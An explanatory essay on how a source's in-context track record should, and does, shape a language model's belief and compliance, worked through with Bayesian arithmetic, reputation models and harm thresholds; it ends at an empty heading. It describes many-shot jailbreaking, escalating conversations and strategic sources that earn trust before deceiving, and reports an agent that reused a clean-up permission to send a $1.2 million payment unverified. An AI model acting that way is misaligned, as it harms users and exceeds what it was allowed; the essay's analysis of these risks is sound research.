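# Does an in-context track record make language models over-trust a source?

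## What the question asks

Much of the text that language models respond to now comes from documents, search results, tools and other AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps), rather than from one person typing a question. In a long session, the same agent or document can appear many times, and by then the model has some evidence of how reliable that source is.

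Suppose a language model is working through a list of factual questions alongside another agent. The agent has answered eight correctly, and the model was able to check each answer. The agent then gets the ninth wrong, on a question the model would probably have answered correctly by itself. Does the model adopt the wrong answer, and if so, has it made a mistake?

A model that trusts a source more because of its track record is not necessarily over-trusting it. An adviser who has been right eight times in a row deserves more trust the ninth time than a stranger does, and anyone who gives that trust will occasionally follow the adviser into an error. The open question is whether models trust a source more or less than its record supports, and whether they are responding to the record at all.

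### Belief, compliance and over-trust

A *source* is whoever or whatever a claim or request comes from, such as an agent, a user, a document or a tool. Its *track record* is its earlier claims or conduct that are still in the model's *context window*, the material available to the model as it replies. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares this window to working memory. It holds the instructions, earlier messages, tool results, documents and the reply in progress, and in several current Claude models it runs to a million tokens (word fragments). A record can also outlast a session if the model writes itself a note and the application puts that note back into the context when the next conversation starts. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains this process for beginners.

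*In-context learning* means learning a task or pattern from examples in the prompt while the model's weights (the numbers set in training, which hold its long-term knowledge) don't change. Getting used to an agent over nine questions would be learning of this kind, so the model would lose it if it started again without the earlier text.

A track record might change a model's *belief*, meaning the probability the model assigns to a source's claim. It might also change the model's *compliance*, meaning whether the model does what the source asks.

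It is hard to infer what a model believes from its answer, because it can give an answer it doesn't rate very highly. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), agreement among peers led models to change their answers, but their reported confidence did not simply rise when they conformed. In a transcript from *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a model remarked that its teammate "oddly picks" Wayne Wang, then gave the same name "for consistency". Without the teammate's message, it had answered correctly. It is hard to call that answer a belief, and the model's stated reason had nothing to do with how often the teammate had been right.

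Compliance matters most for requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Developers fine-tune models (train them further on selected examples) to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets around this training. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the training cannot cover every situation, and attackers can exploit the gaps.

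But an agent can be too compliant without any attacker. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking during a routine file clean-up. The agent writes itself a note not to ask for confirmation, and in a later simulated task it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agent extended the permission it had for the clean-up to a large payment. It didn't misjudge a claim, because the user never made one.

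*Over-trust* is believing or obeying a source more than its record and the stakes justify. A sensible reader would also give a source more influence after a good record, so an increase in influence is not by itself over-trust. To identify over-trust, one has to know how much more influence the record warrants. For belief, this can be calculated with Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. For compliance, it also depends on how much damage would follow if the source turned out to be bad.

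Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a change of answer was warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer proved correct. By that test, a model that accepts the agent's wrong ninth answer may have done nothing wrong, while a model that accepts a very unreliable agent's answer has made a mistake even if the answer happens to be right.

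Without a standard, it is also possible to see good judgment where there isn't any. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models with fallible partners in invented scenarios whose rules are fully specified, so the best action can be calculated exactly. In one pair of scenarios, the model picks a contract for a partner that has just succeeded or just failed. The best choice is to keep the basic contract after a success and to switch to one that pays by performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and a still more protective one after the failure. Both models adjusted to the record in the right direction, but they trusted the partner too little in both cases. Comparing the two choices only with each other would not have revealed this. The paper's framework also accounts for the stakes, since a reliable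 partner's work can still be worth checking when an error would be very serious.

### How to express influence

Percentages are an awkward way to measure how much a source changes a model's confidence in an answer. Researchers can instead use *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability the model gives to the answer. The *log-odds shift* is the change in log-odds after a source endorses the answer.

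In an invented example, the model on its own gives the agent's wrong answer to the ninth question a probability of 20%. That probability would rise to 50% if a stranger endorsed the answer, and to 80% if the agent with eight right answers endorsed it.

| | Probability | Odds, p/(1−p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| A stranger endorses it | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| The agent with the record endorses it | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |

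The stranger's log-odds shift is 1.39 and the agent's is 2.77, so the record accounts for half of the agent's influence. Percentages would obscure this because equal shifts in log-odds change the probability less near 0% and 100%. A shift of 1.39 takes the model from 50% to 80%, but a second shift of the same size takes it only to 94%.

A stranger, meaning a source with no track record, can have a large effect on a model's answers, but the stranger's row is the one an experimenter is most tempted to leave out. The model tested in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) endorsed false answers to 14.2% of questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, when it saw no peers, and to 32.6% after it read responses from peers who were all wrong. Those peers had no record of being right. If they had had one, an experimenter who left out the stranger's row would have attributed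 the whole increase to the record.

The case of the ninth answer is a standard experiment called the *flip test*, in which a source that has been reliable gives a wrong answer. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model five rounds of questions with the answers of two peer agents, one always right and the other always wrong. They then swapped the two, so that the good peer gave the wrong answer and the bad peer the right one. They read a sharp fall in the model's accuracy as a sign that it had been relying on the record. That seems fair, but a perfectly rational model's accuracy would fall about as much on questions it could not answer for itself. The flip test can show that a model uses a record, but it does not by itself show that the model uses it too much. Zhou and colleagues do warn of over-reliance on peers that were once reliable and later fail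 or become compromised.

### Records, stated reliability and reputation

A model can get some idea of how good a source is in several ways, and experiments that look alike often differ in which of these they provide.

In an *observed record*, the model sees the source's earlier answers or actions case by case and has to assess them itself. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of record, showing the model past questions and each peer's answers. The model has to work out which answers were right, keep a tally for each source, and use that tally when it faces a new question. Its judgment is limited by its own knowledge, so a source that shares its misconceptions will appear to have an excellent record.

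*Stated reliability* means that a sentence in the prompt gives the source's score without showing any cases. Shapira and colleagues told the model that a source "has been correct on {p}% of previous questions", and varied the percentage. The model doesn't have to work out the source's reliability, but it does have to trust that whoever wrote the prompt reported it accurately.

A rational reader who accepted both an honest score and the cases behind it would treat them as much the same evidence, but models may not. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, sometimes stating the odds (a 70% chance of $100, for example) and sometimes listing past payouts from which the models could infer them. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose in a similar way under both formats, while ordinary conversational models chose very differently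 when given a history instead of stated odds. The study tested gambles, not sources, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a good reason not to use a stated percentage as a substitute for a record.

Models may also trust a source because of *reputation learned in training*, which needs nothing in the context beyond a name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models content with the same meaning that differed only in the outlet, journal or shop attached to it. Several models had strong and predictable favourites. Some of these preferences suited the subject, with models picking the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Telling the models to disregard the source mostly failed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly found that when two sources contradicted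 each other on a matter of fact, models tended to side with the more popular one.

Fine-tuning experiments from 2023 suggest how a reputation could form. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of made-up chatbots from two made-up news outlets. When one outlet was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the model repeated the better outlet's account of 92% of the chatbots for which it had seen no other evidence. With only two outlets, the best policy is to side with the better one every time, so this isn't over-trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) labelled sources with random strings. They found that in later training a model absorbed new statements slightly more readily if they carried a label previously attached to consistent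 statements.

All of that learning is stored in the weights before the conversation begins. To study a track record built up in context, it is therefore better to use an unfamiliar source, such as "Agent B", than one the model already knows, such as the BBC.

### Three views, and evidence of different kinds

One view is that after a model sees a source be right or behave well, it trusts the source more than that record justifies, and extends that trust to matters the record has no bearing on.

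A rival view is that models largely ignore which sources have been right before and respond instead to immediate cues, such as how plausible the latest answer looks or how many peers agree with it.

The remaining view is that the model's behavior only resembles trust in a source. On this view, the model is continuing a pattern set by a run of similar exchanges, or responding to some other feature of a long conversation.

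Studies of many-shot jailbreaking, escalating conversations and sycophancy do not cleanly test whether a source's good track record makes a model over-trust it. They seem relevant because each involves a model yielding to something in its context, but they measure different things.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, to get the model to do the same. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes prompts with up to 256 invented dialogues between a user and a compliant assistant, followed by the harmful question the attacker wants answered. Nobody in these dialogues earns any trust, and the user repeatedly asks for dangerous things, so a model that tracked the user's conduct should become less compliant as the number of examples grows. If it becomes more compliant instead, it is more likely to be continuing a pattern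 than trusting the user.

An escalating conversation starts with *harmless turns*, messages with no objectionable request, and moves step by step towards a request the model should refuse. The user builds up something like a good record, but other things change too. The model's own earlier replies are in its context, and each makes the next a smaller step. The discussion has supplied vocabulary and detail that the final request can use. The context has also grown longer, and according to Anthropic, accuracy and recall degrade as it grows. When a model gives in at the tenth turn, the record or any of these other changes could be responsible, and comparing the tenth turn with the first will not show which.

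*Sycophancy* is giving a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants, and most tests of it involve no track record. In Shapira and colleagues' basic set-up, the user makes a single claim about a factual question, either in the opening prompt or as a challenge after the model has answered. The user has no history of right or wrong answers, so the test measures the influence of a bare assertion, which corresponds to the stranger's row in the table above. A model could do badly on this test and still weigh records sensibly, or do well and still trust a user far too much after eight right answers.

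## How much a record of accuracy should raise belief

The calculation is simplest for a source whose accuracy the model already knows. Take a question with four options. The source picks the right one with probability r, and when it errs it picks one of the three wrong options at random. It now endorses option B. If B is right, the chance of that endorsement was r. If another option is right, the source had to make a mistake (probability 1−r) and then land on B out of three wrong options, so the chance was (1−r)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on B by the ratio of the two chances, 3r/(1−r). In log-odds, using natural logarithms:

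shift = log(3r/(1−r))

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) use this formula as a benchmark for language models. The two small models they compared with it fell well short.

The shift in log-odds is the same whatever the model believed beforehand. An endorsement from a source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 57, a shift of 4.04. At r = 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, the ratio is 1 and the model should not change its belief. Below 25% the shift is negative. A source that is right only 5% of the time is wrong more often than a guesser would be, so its endorsement of B should cut the odds on B to about a sixth of their previous value.

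This calculation assumes that a source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options and are independent of the model's own mistakes. The first assumption fails on a question built around a popular misconception. If all of a source's mistakes land on the one tempting option, its endorsement of that option multiplies the odds by only r/(1−r), which is 19 rather than 57 for the 95% source. The second assumption fails if the source is a copy of the same model given the same prompt. The copy would mostly repeat the model's mistakes, so its agreement adds very little evidence.

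### Learning the reliability from the record

The model usually has to estimate r from the source's past answers. The textbook method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and reweights those values after each answer. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the chance that the next answer is right is (s+1)/(s+f+2), and the chance that it is wrong is (f+1)/(s+f+2). Substituting these for r and 1−r gives a multiplier of 3(s+1)/(f+1). For a flawless record of n answers, the multiplier is 3(n+1).

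The last column below shows what happens to an answer that the model would give a 20% chance on its own.

| Record | Expected reliability | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds shift | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3 | 1.10 | 43% |
| 5 right out of 5 | 86% | 18 | 2.89 | 82% |
| 8 right out of 8 | 90% | 27 | 3.30 | 87% |
| 20 right out of 20 | 95% | 63 | 4.14 | 94% |
| 19 right out of 20 | 91% | 30 | 3.40 | 88% |

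In the invented example of the ninth answer, the model's confidence in the answer rose from 20% to 50% when a stranger gave it, and to 80% when the agent with eight right answers did. By this standard, the model gave the stranger slightly too much weight and the agent slightly too little. It favored a wrong answer without over-trusting the agent that gave it.

Each right answer adds 3 to the multiplier, which is a smaller proportional increase each time. The first right answer raises the log-odds by 0.69, the sixth by 0.15 and the twenty-first by less than 0.05. A model whose trust rose by the same amount in log-odds with every right answer would fairly soon trust the source more than this standard justifies.

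A wrong answer changes the multiplier much more than a right one does. The first error halves it, however long the record is. If a source gives twenty right answers and then a wrong one, its multiplier drops from 63 to 31.5, and it needs another twenty-one right answers to return to 63.

All these numbers depend on the prior. A uniform prior is equivalent to starting the record with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer. That is rather generous to a stranger on a four-choice question, since it assumes twice the accuracy of a guesser. A more sceptical reader could start with one imaginary right answer and three wrong ones, which would make the multipliers 1 with no record, 6 after five right answers and 21 after twenty. Each is a third of the earlier figure, but the relative effect of the record is unchanged, so twenty right answers still make the source 21 times as influential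 as a stranger.

A firmer prior changes that too. Someone who has dealt with many such sources and found nearly all of them right about half the time might start with ten imaginary right answers and ten imaginary wrong ones. Twenty correct answers then give a multiplier of 9, only three times the stranger's. To show that a model trusts a record too much, an experimenter therefore has to say what the model could reasonably have assumed before the record began.

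Engineers have long used the same arithmetic. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed it in *The Beta Reputation System* for rating traders on the internet. The beta distribution describes how likely each value of r is after a given record. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give an expected reliability of 0.8. On a four-choice question, this gives a multiplier of 12.

### When to give up one's own answer

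Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a probability c, and the source, whose reliability is r, picks the other one. The odds on the source's answer start at (1−c)/c, and the endorsement multiplies them by r/(1−r). The resulting odds are above 1 exactly when r is greater than c. So the model should switch if the source's reliability exceeds its confidence in its own answer. Otherwise it should keep its answer, but with less confidence.

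After eight right answers out of eight, a model that started from a uniform prior should switch whenever it is less than 90% sure. With no record, r is 50% and the source should not move the model at all. (On four options the same prior gave a stranger a multiplier of 3, which shows how arbitrary a uniform prior can be.)

The rule also holds for four options if the model spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the other three. If it gives the source's answer more than an even share of that doubt, a less accurate source should be enough to make it switch. A model that gives 60% to its own choice and 30% to the source's should switch for any source that is right more than 40% of the time.

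A model that follows this rule will give up some correct answers. If it is 80% sure of its answer and a source that is 95% reliable contradicts it, its answer still has a 17% chance of being right. A flip test consists entirely of cases where the model's original answer is right.

### Sources that are waiting for something

So far we have assumed that the source has the same chance of being right on every question. This does not hold for a strategic source, which answers accurately at first in order to deceive later, so its early answers can be a poor guide to its later ones.

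Suppose 5% of sources are strategic and always tell the truth early on, while the other 95% are honest and right 95% of the time. A strategic source is certain to get its first twenty answers right, but an honest one does so only 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). After twenty correct answers, the odds of strategic to honest go from 5:95 to about 5:34, so the chance that the source is strategic rises from 5% to about 13%. After fifty correct answers it would be 41%, and after a hundred, 90%.

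Suppose a strategic source would lie on the twenty-first question. The chance that this source gives the right answer is 87% times 95%, or 83%. For a source from the same population with no record, it would be 90%. On a four-choice question, these chances give multipliers of about 14 and 28, so the flawless record should halve the source's influence on this question. One early mistake would instead have raised its influence, because strategic sources never make early mistakes in this example. A source that made one must be honest, so its endorsement should get the full multiplier of 57.

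Relying heavily on that last result would be unwise. A strategic source that knew about this reasoning could plant a mistake. A strategic source that was no better informed than the honest ones would also make mistakes, and the record would then leave the 5% unchanged. But the twenty answers give no reassurance about the source's motives in any of these versions.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is the classic treatment. In its model, a listener must decide whether to trust an informed speaker whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The speaker may be a friend, who wants the listener to choose well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They meet repeatedly, with more at stake on some occasions than others, and after each one the listener finds out whether the message was true. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy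 and ends its influence. An enemy therefore has a reason to be accurate and useful for a while, and lies when the gain from one lie is larger than the value of being believed later.

A true message should reassure the listener more when an enemy would have been more likely to lie on that occasion. If enemies lied half the time, each true message would halve the odds that the source was an enemy, and twenty of them would reduce a 5% suspicion to about one in twenty million. If enemies never lied on small matters, twenty true messages about them would leave the suspicion at 5%.

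However, enemies can't all wait until the stakes are high to lie. If they did, listeners would expect the lie and discount it. Listeners would also believe everything said earlier, so an enemy would gain more by lying early. In equilibrium, then, some enemies lie early, and an early truth is some evidence of good faith, though less than a naive listener assumes.

In Sobel's model, a lie is unmistakable. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to sources with imperfect information, such as insiders and market gurus. The public then can't tell a lie from an honest error, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. This is closer to the situation of a language model dealing with an agent that is sometimes wrong even when honest.

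In a more recent model, a sender can deceive the buyer repeatedly instead of betraying them once. One of the senders in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) passes off a low-quality product as a good one with probability equal to the buyer's current trust divided by a constant. With a constant of 2, it deceives 10% of the time when trust is at 0.2 and 45% of the time when trust is at 0.9. The buyer's growing trust makes this sender less reliable, so the average of its past behavior will overstate its current reliability.

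*The Confidence Game* (2026) observes that most of these theories also assume the listener learns about the source no matter what action it takes. But a model that adopts an agent's answer without checking it may never find out whether the answer was right, and an unchecked answer shouldn't count towards the agent's record.

The xz Utils backdoor of 2024 is a real case of someone doing reliable work for years before abusing the trust it earned. xz Utils is a compression tool included in most Linux distributions. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. Other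 developers reasonably saw the earlier contributions as evidence of skill, but those contributions were poor evidence of the contributor's intentions.

How large the strategic share should be depends on a judgment about the source. The plain formula is enough for a calculator tool, which has no plans, unless someone has tampered with it. An anonymous account that volunteers for a sensitive job should get a larger strategic share.

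### Easy questions and unfamiliar subjects

A genuine record can also mislead if the source earned it on questions that almost anyone could answer. Suppose a skilled source gets 99% of easy questions right and an unskilled one gets 95%. Twenty right answers in a row multiply the odds that the source is skilled by (0.99/0.95)^20, or about 2.3. If the figures on hard questions are 90% and 40%, a single right answer multiplies the odds by 2.25, about as much as all twenty easy ones.

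A simple count of right and wrong answers treats all questions as equally difficult. If all twenty questions were easy, the estimate of 95% may well be accurate for another easy question but far too high for a difficult one.

Low-stakes questions have a similar defect, but it comes from the source's motives rather than its skill. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favorably. Jøsang and Ismail's system can counter the first tactic by weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that many trivial sales cannot dominate the rating. It can counter the second by giving less weight to feedback from people with poor reputations. The second remedy applies to a language model when it learns of a source's record through another agent's praise.

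However, weighting transactions by value does not help when a source handles something important for the first time. Reweighting its small transactions cannot show how it behaves when it would benefit from lying.

Accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another. Suppose an agent has answered twenty geography questions correctly and the next question is about drug doses. If there is an even chance that its skill carries over and an even chance that the model should treat it as an agent with no track record, its expected reliability is halfway between 95% and 50%, or about 73%. The multiplier then drops from 63 to 8.

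More correct geography answers should barely raise belief in the source's medical claims. Even an infinite flawless record in geography would bring the expected reliability only to 75% and the multiplier to 9. The remaining doubt is about whether accuracy in geography carries over to medicine, and only answers about medicine can reduce it. A model that grew steadily more willing to accept medical claims after the source had correctly named one or two hundred capital cities would be over-trusting the source, even though all those answers were right.

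### A source that has changed

A source's track record may be out of date because the source has changed. An agent's operator can swap the underlying model, a website can change hands, and an attacker can take over an account. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that beta trust models assume each party's probability of behaving well stays the same over time.

Jøsang and Ismail handle gradual change with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the old totals by this factor before adding each new rating. A factor of 1 keeps every rating at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. With a factor of 0.9, twenty right answers count as much as about nine undiscounted ones, and the multiplier on a four-choice question is 29 instead of 63. At that factor, a flawless record of any length cannot raise the multiplier above 33.

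With forgetting, the timing of an error also matters. If the source errs and then gives twenty right answers, the multiplier is about 26, so the source has nearly recovered. If it gives the twenty right answers first and then errs, the multiplier is about 13. A plain count would give the same multiplier in both cases. Whether forgetting is better than a plain count depends on how quickly such sources change. A forgetting factor set too low discards good evidence about a stable source.

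A sudden takeover is harder to handle because the earlier answers contain no sign of it, so the model has to draw on information outside the record. If there is a 5% chance that somebody new is now answering, and that person would be right half the time, the multiplier after twenty flawless answers falls from 63 to 41. A sudden change of style or an odd request might justify a much higher figure than 5%.

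### When the model marks the answers itself

All the calculations so far assume that someone has checked each answer against the truth. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call trust built on such checks outcome-based. For example, the maker of a pregnancy test can compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant. A language model can sometimes do something similar by running an agent's code or redoing the agent's arithmetic. Often, though, it can only compare an answer with what it already believes, and von Sydow and colleagues call trust built this way belief-based.

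*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, of how a rational listener could revise its belief in a claim and its trust in the source at the same time. In the model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random, like a coin flip. Suppose the listener gives the source an even chance of being reliable and then hears a claim that it considered only 10% likely. Its belief in the claim should rise to 25%, and its belief that the source is reliable should fall from 50% to 17%. If it had considered the claim 90% likely, its belief that the source is reliable should have risen to 64%.

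In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's alternative, reliability can take any value, including values below chance. A listener can then treat a claim as evidence for its opposite, for example when a used-car dealer insists that one car is better than another. Collins and colleagues found that people revise their opinion of a source, without being prompted, according to how expected its claims are.

This method is circular, because the listener uses its beliefs to grade the source and then uses the source to adjust those beliefs. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated the consequences. Some agents used Olsson's method to revise their trust in the source, while others assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time. When the source's accuracy was well above chance, the agents that revised their trust ended up with slightly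 less accurate beliefs than those that kept it fixed.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, found much the same with groups of 30 to 90 agents. Revising trust made little difference to accuracy, but it polarized the agents, leaving some almost certain that a claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. This happened even among agents that never communicated. An agent that leans far enough one way can start to treat contrary reports as coming from a source that is usually wrong, and so count them as evidence for its own view.

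The agents in these simulations faced a harder task than a language model usually does. They judged their sources on a single disputed claim and began with no opinion about it, whereas an in-context record normally covers many separate questions, and a language model knows something about most of them. Von Sydow and colleagues describe further simulations in which agents with some prior knowledge did slightly better by revising their trust than by keeping it fixed, although errors stayed high in many conditions.

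A source's agreement with the model on separate questions can be fairly good evidence of the source's accuracy, provided their mistakes are independent. If the model is only guessing among four options, agreement is no evidence. But if the model is 70% sure of its own answer each time, and its confidence is accurate, eight agreements in a row give a multiplier of about 23, compared with 27 for eight confirmed answers.

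Two language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one source in twenty is an echo, which always gives the answer the model would give. If a source agrees with the model on eight straight questions, and the model is 70% confident in each answer, the chance that the source is an echo rises from 5% to about 88%, because an independent source would very probably have disagreed at least once. An echo's agreement on the next question adds no evidence. If the source disagrees, the model can rule out a perfect echo, but the source could still share most of the model's blind spots and have a few of its own.

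## Whether good conduct should earn compliance with a risky request

A record of correct answers is direct evidence that a source will get the next answer right, but a run of harmless messages is much weaker evidence that a user can be trusted with a risky request. Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter, then a recipe, then a spreadsheet formula, and then asks how to get into someone else's email account. The first three requests gave the user nothing to misuse, so the lack of misuse is little evidence of good intentions.

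A model deciding whether to comply with a request also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. That harm doesn't change the probability that a claim is true, so a model should believe a source that is 95% likely to be right, however bad a mistake would be. But it should not explain how to make a nerve agent to a user who is 95% likely to mean well, because a mistake could kill many people.

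A model can have good reason to believe everything a source reports and still have no reason to obey it. If a weather service has been right a thousand times, the model has good reason to trust its forecasts. But if the next forecast includes an instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger, that record is no reason to comply.

### What a harmless message costs

The argument against rewarding harmless turns has four steps:

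1. Harmless messages cost an attacker almost nothing. A program can write a hundred of them.
2. Attackers will therefore send them nearly as often as honest users do.
3. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other.
4. So harmless messages barely change the probability that the sender means harm.

Suppose one sender in 1,000 is malicious, and 90% of honest senders and 80% of malicious ones behave harmlessly at first. Out of a million senders, 899,100 honest ones and 800 malicious ones would then start harmlessly. About 1 in 1,125 of the senders who start harmlessly would therefore be malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all senders. The harmless start shifts the log-odds by 0.12, whereas the first right answer from an unknown source shifted them by 0.69 under the uniform prior.

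Harmless turns after the first don't lower the risk much. An attacker who has decided to start harmlessly will normally continue that way until making the dangerous request, so they are almost as likely as an honest user to send harmless messages in turns two to ten. The risk therefore stays close to 1 in 1,125. If each of the ten turns were an independent test with the same percentages, it would fall to about 1 in 3,200.

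The risky request is much better evidence of the sender's intent than the messages before it. Suppose half of malicious senders eventually ask for a particular dangerous thing, and only 1% of honest senders do. The request then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. Taking the harmless opening into account would lower a model's estimate of the probability that the sender is malicious from 4.8% to 4.3%.

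The weakest step is the estimate of how often attackers open harmlessly, since many don't bother. If only 20% of malicious senders did, a harmless opening would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500, a useful reduction. However, this evidence would weaken once models became more compliant in response to it, because attackers would learn to open harmlessly, as those who gradually escalate a conversation already do.

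### How much harm is at stake

A model should comply only if the probability of misuse times the harm is less than the benefit:

p × H < B

H should include only the harm that the model's help would add, so it is small for information that anyone can find in a library. The table shows how large the harm can be before the model should refuse, assuming for simplicity that every malicious sender would misuse the help and no honest sender would.

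| What the model has seen | Probability of misuse | Harm must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times the benefit |
| A harmless opening | 1 in 1,125 | 1,125 times the benefit |
| A record 100 times as common among honest senders | about 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 times the benefit |
| A record 1,000 times as common among honest senders | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times the benefit |

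The harmless opening changes the right decision only for requests whose harm is between 1,000 and 1,125 times the benefit. Few requests will fall in that range, and nobody can estimate harm precisely enough to know which ones do.

A strong record matters far more, but a large enough harm still outweighs it. Suppose an answer would save an honest user an hour of work, but a malicious user would use it to kill someone with fifty years, or about 438,000 hours, left to live. Even if an hour of saved work counts as much as an hour of life, a record 100 times as common among honest senders would not justify answering, because the expected loss is more than four hours per request. A record 1,000 times as common would justify it, but not if the answer could kill three people.

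These probabilities describe everyone who might send the same conversation. If 1,125 people send it and one of them is malicious, the model cannot refuse that person and help the other 1,124, so it has to pick the reply with the best overall outcome. That may well mean answering a question about household chemicals for everyone, including the rare person who plans to poison someone, but it means turning away many honest biologists when the question is about enhancing a pathogen.

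### Records that are harder to fake

Some conduct is hard for an attacker to imitate, so the argument against trusting easily faked signals doesn't apply to it. A model that ignored such conduct would discard good evidence.

A security researcher might have an identity confirmed by their employer and a record of years spent reporting software flaws to the companies responsible. If 30% of the honest people who ask for help with an exploit could show such a record, and only 0.03% of the malicious ones could, the record would belong in the last row of the table. A verified identity also gives the researcher something to lose, because they can't replace their name and career as easily as an anonymous user who gets caught can open a new account.

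A language model usually sees only text, and a user can type "my employer has verified my identity" as easily as a polite greeting. The application therefore has to check the claim and pass the result to the model through a channel that the user can't write to.

How convincing a good record is also depends on what the source could gain by abusing the trust it earns, so a record that took a lot of work to build can be convincing for a modest request and still quite unconvincing for a very dangerous one. Whoever was behind the xz Utils backdoor put in more than two years of useful work, which would be far too much effort for a discount code but not for a way into a large share of the world's Linux machines.

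However, a model that never learned from experience would be tiresome to work with. If a user has approved the same kind of file deletion nine times and the files are easy to restore, asking a tenth time has little point and can even make things less safe. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically.

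The threshold allows this without a special exception. When H is small, weak evidence about what the user wants is enough to go ahead. But the nine approvals are evidence about deleting files of that kind, not about sending money, which is where the agent in *The Memory Trap* went wrong.

### Facts that change the request

Earlier turns can also make a risky request reasonable because of the information they contain. If a user shares the code and configuration of their own web server over twenty messages and then asks the model to look for ways to break into it, the model has some reason to think this is a security check. It would have the same reason if the user had pasted everything into the first message, but not if the twenty messages had been equally pleasant but about gardening.

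Facts of this kind can lower the probability of misuse, raise the benefit, or reduce the harm that the model's help would add. OpenAI relies on the last of these when it lets models translate or summarize some sensitive material supplied by the user, because the user already has the material and a translation adds little risk. This exception covers only information, so describing a forbidden action as a translation does not permit the model to carry it out.

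A model cannot check many of the claims that users make. In one example from OpenAI's guidance, a user claims to run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The guidance says the model should list common methods without detailed instructions, but refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse the list, but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused.

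By contrast, when a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate, OpenAI wants the model to give general arguments and not tailor them to his circumstances. His claim may be true, but if the model tailored its arguments to him, it would have to accept such claims from everybody. Anyone could then get around OpenAI's ban on targeted political manipulation by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

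Both decisions make sense under the threshold, although OpenAI does not present them as calculations. Both claims are weak evidence of who is asking, but the potential harms differ. A list of common shoplifting methods does little harm if misused and helps many shopkeepers, whereas OpenAI treats targeted political manipulation as serious enough to forbid outright.

### Signs of bad intent

Bad conduct can be much more informative than good conduct, because honest users have little reason to imitate it. Suppose one honest user in 100,000 announces a plan to hurt someone, perhaps as a tasteless joke, and one malicious user in 20 does. The announcement multiplies the odds of malice by 5,000, which raises the probability of malice from 1 in 1,000 to 83%. Even if every harmless turn counted as independent evidence, cancelling that one message would take 73 of them.

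OpenAI's rules have the same asymmetry. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the model should calculate it and may add a safety warning. If the user says they are building the bomb and want to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, even though the calculation is identical and the formula is in any school textbook. OpenAI reasons that helping after such a statement would implicitly endorse the plan. This rule is stricter than the expected-harm threshold, since refusing the calculation prevents almost no harm.

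When the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, OpenAI tells its models to assume the best and help. The models should never ask what the user intends in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would reveal little, since a malicious user would simply give an innocent answer.

### What developers tell their models

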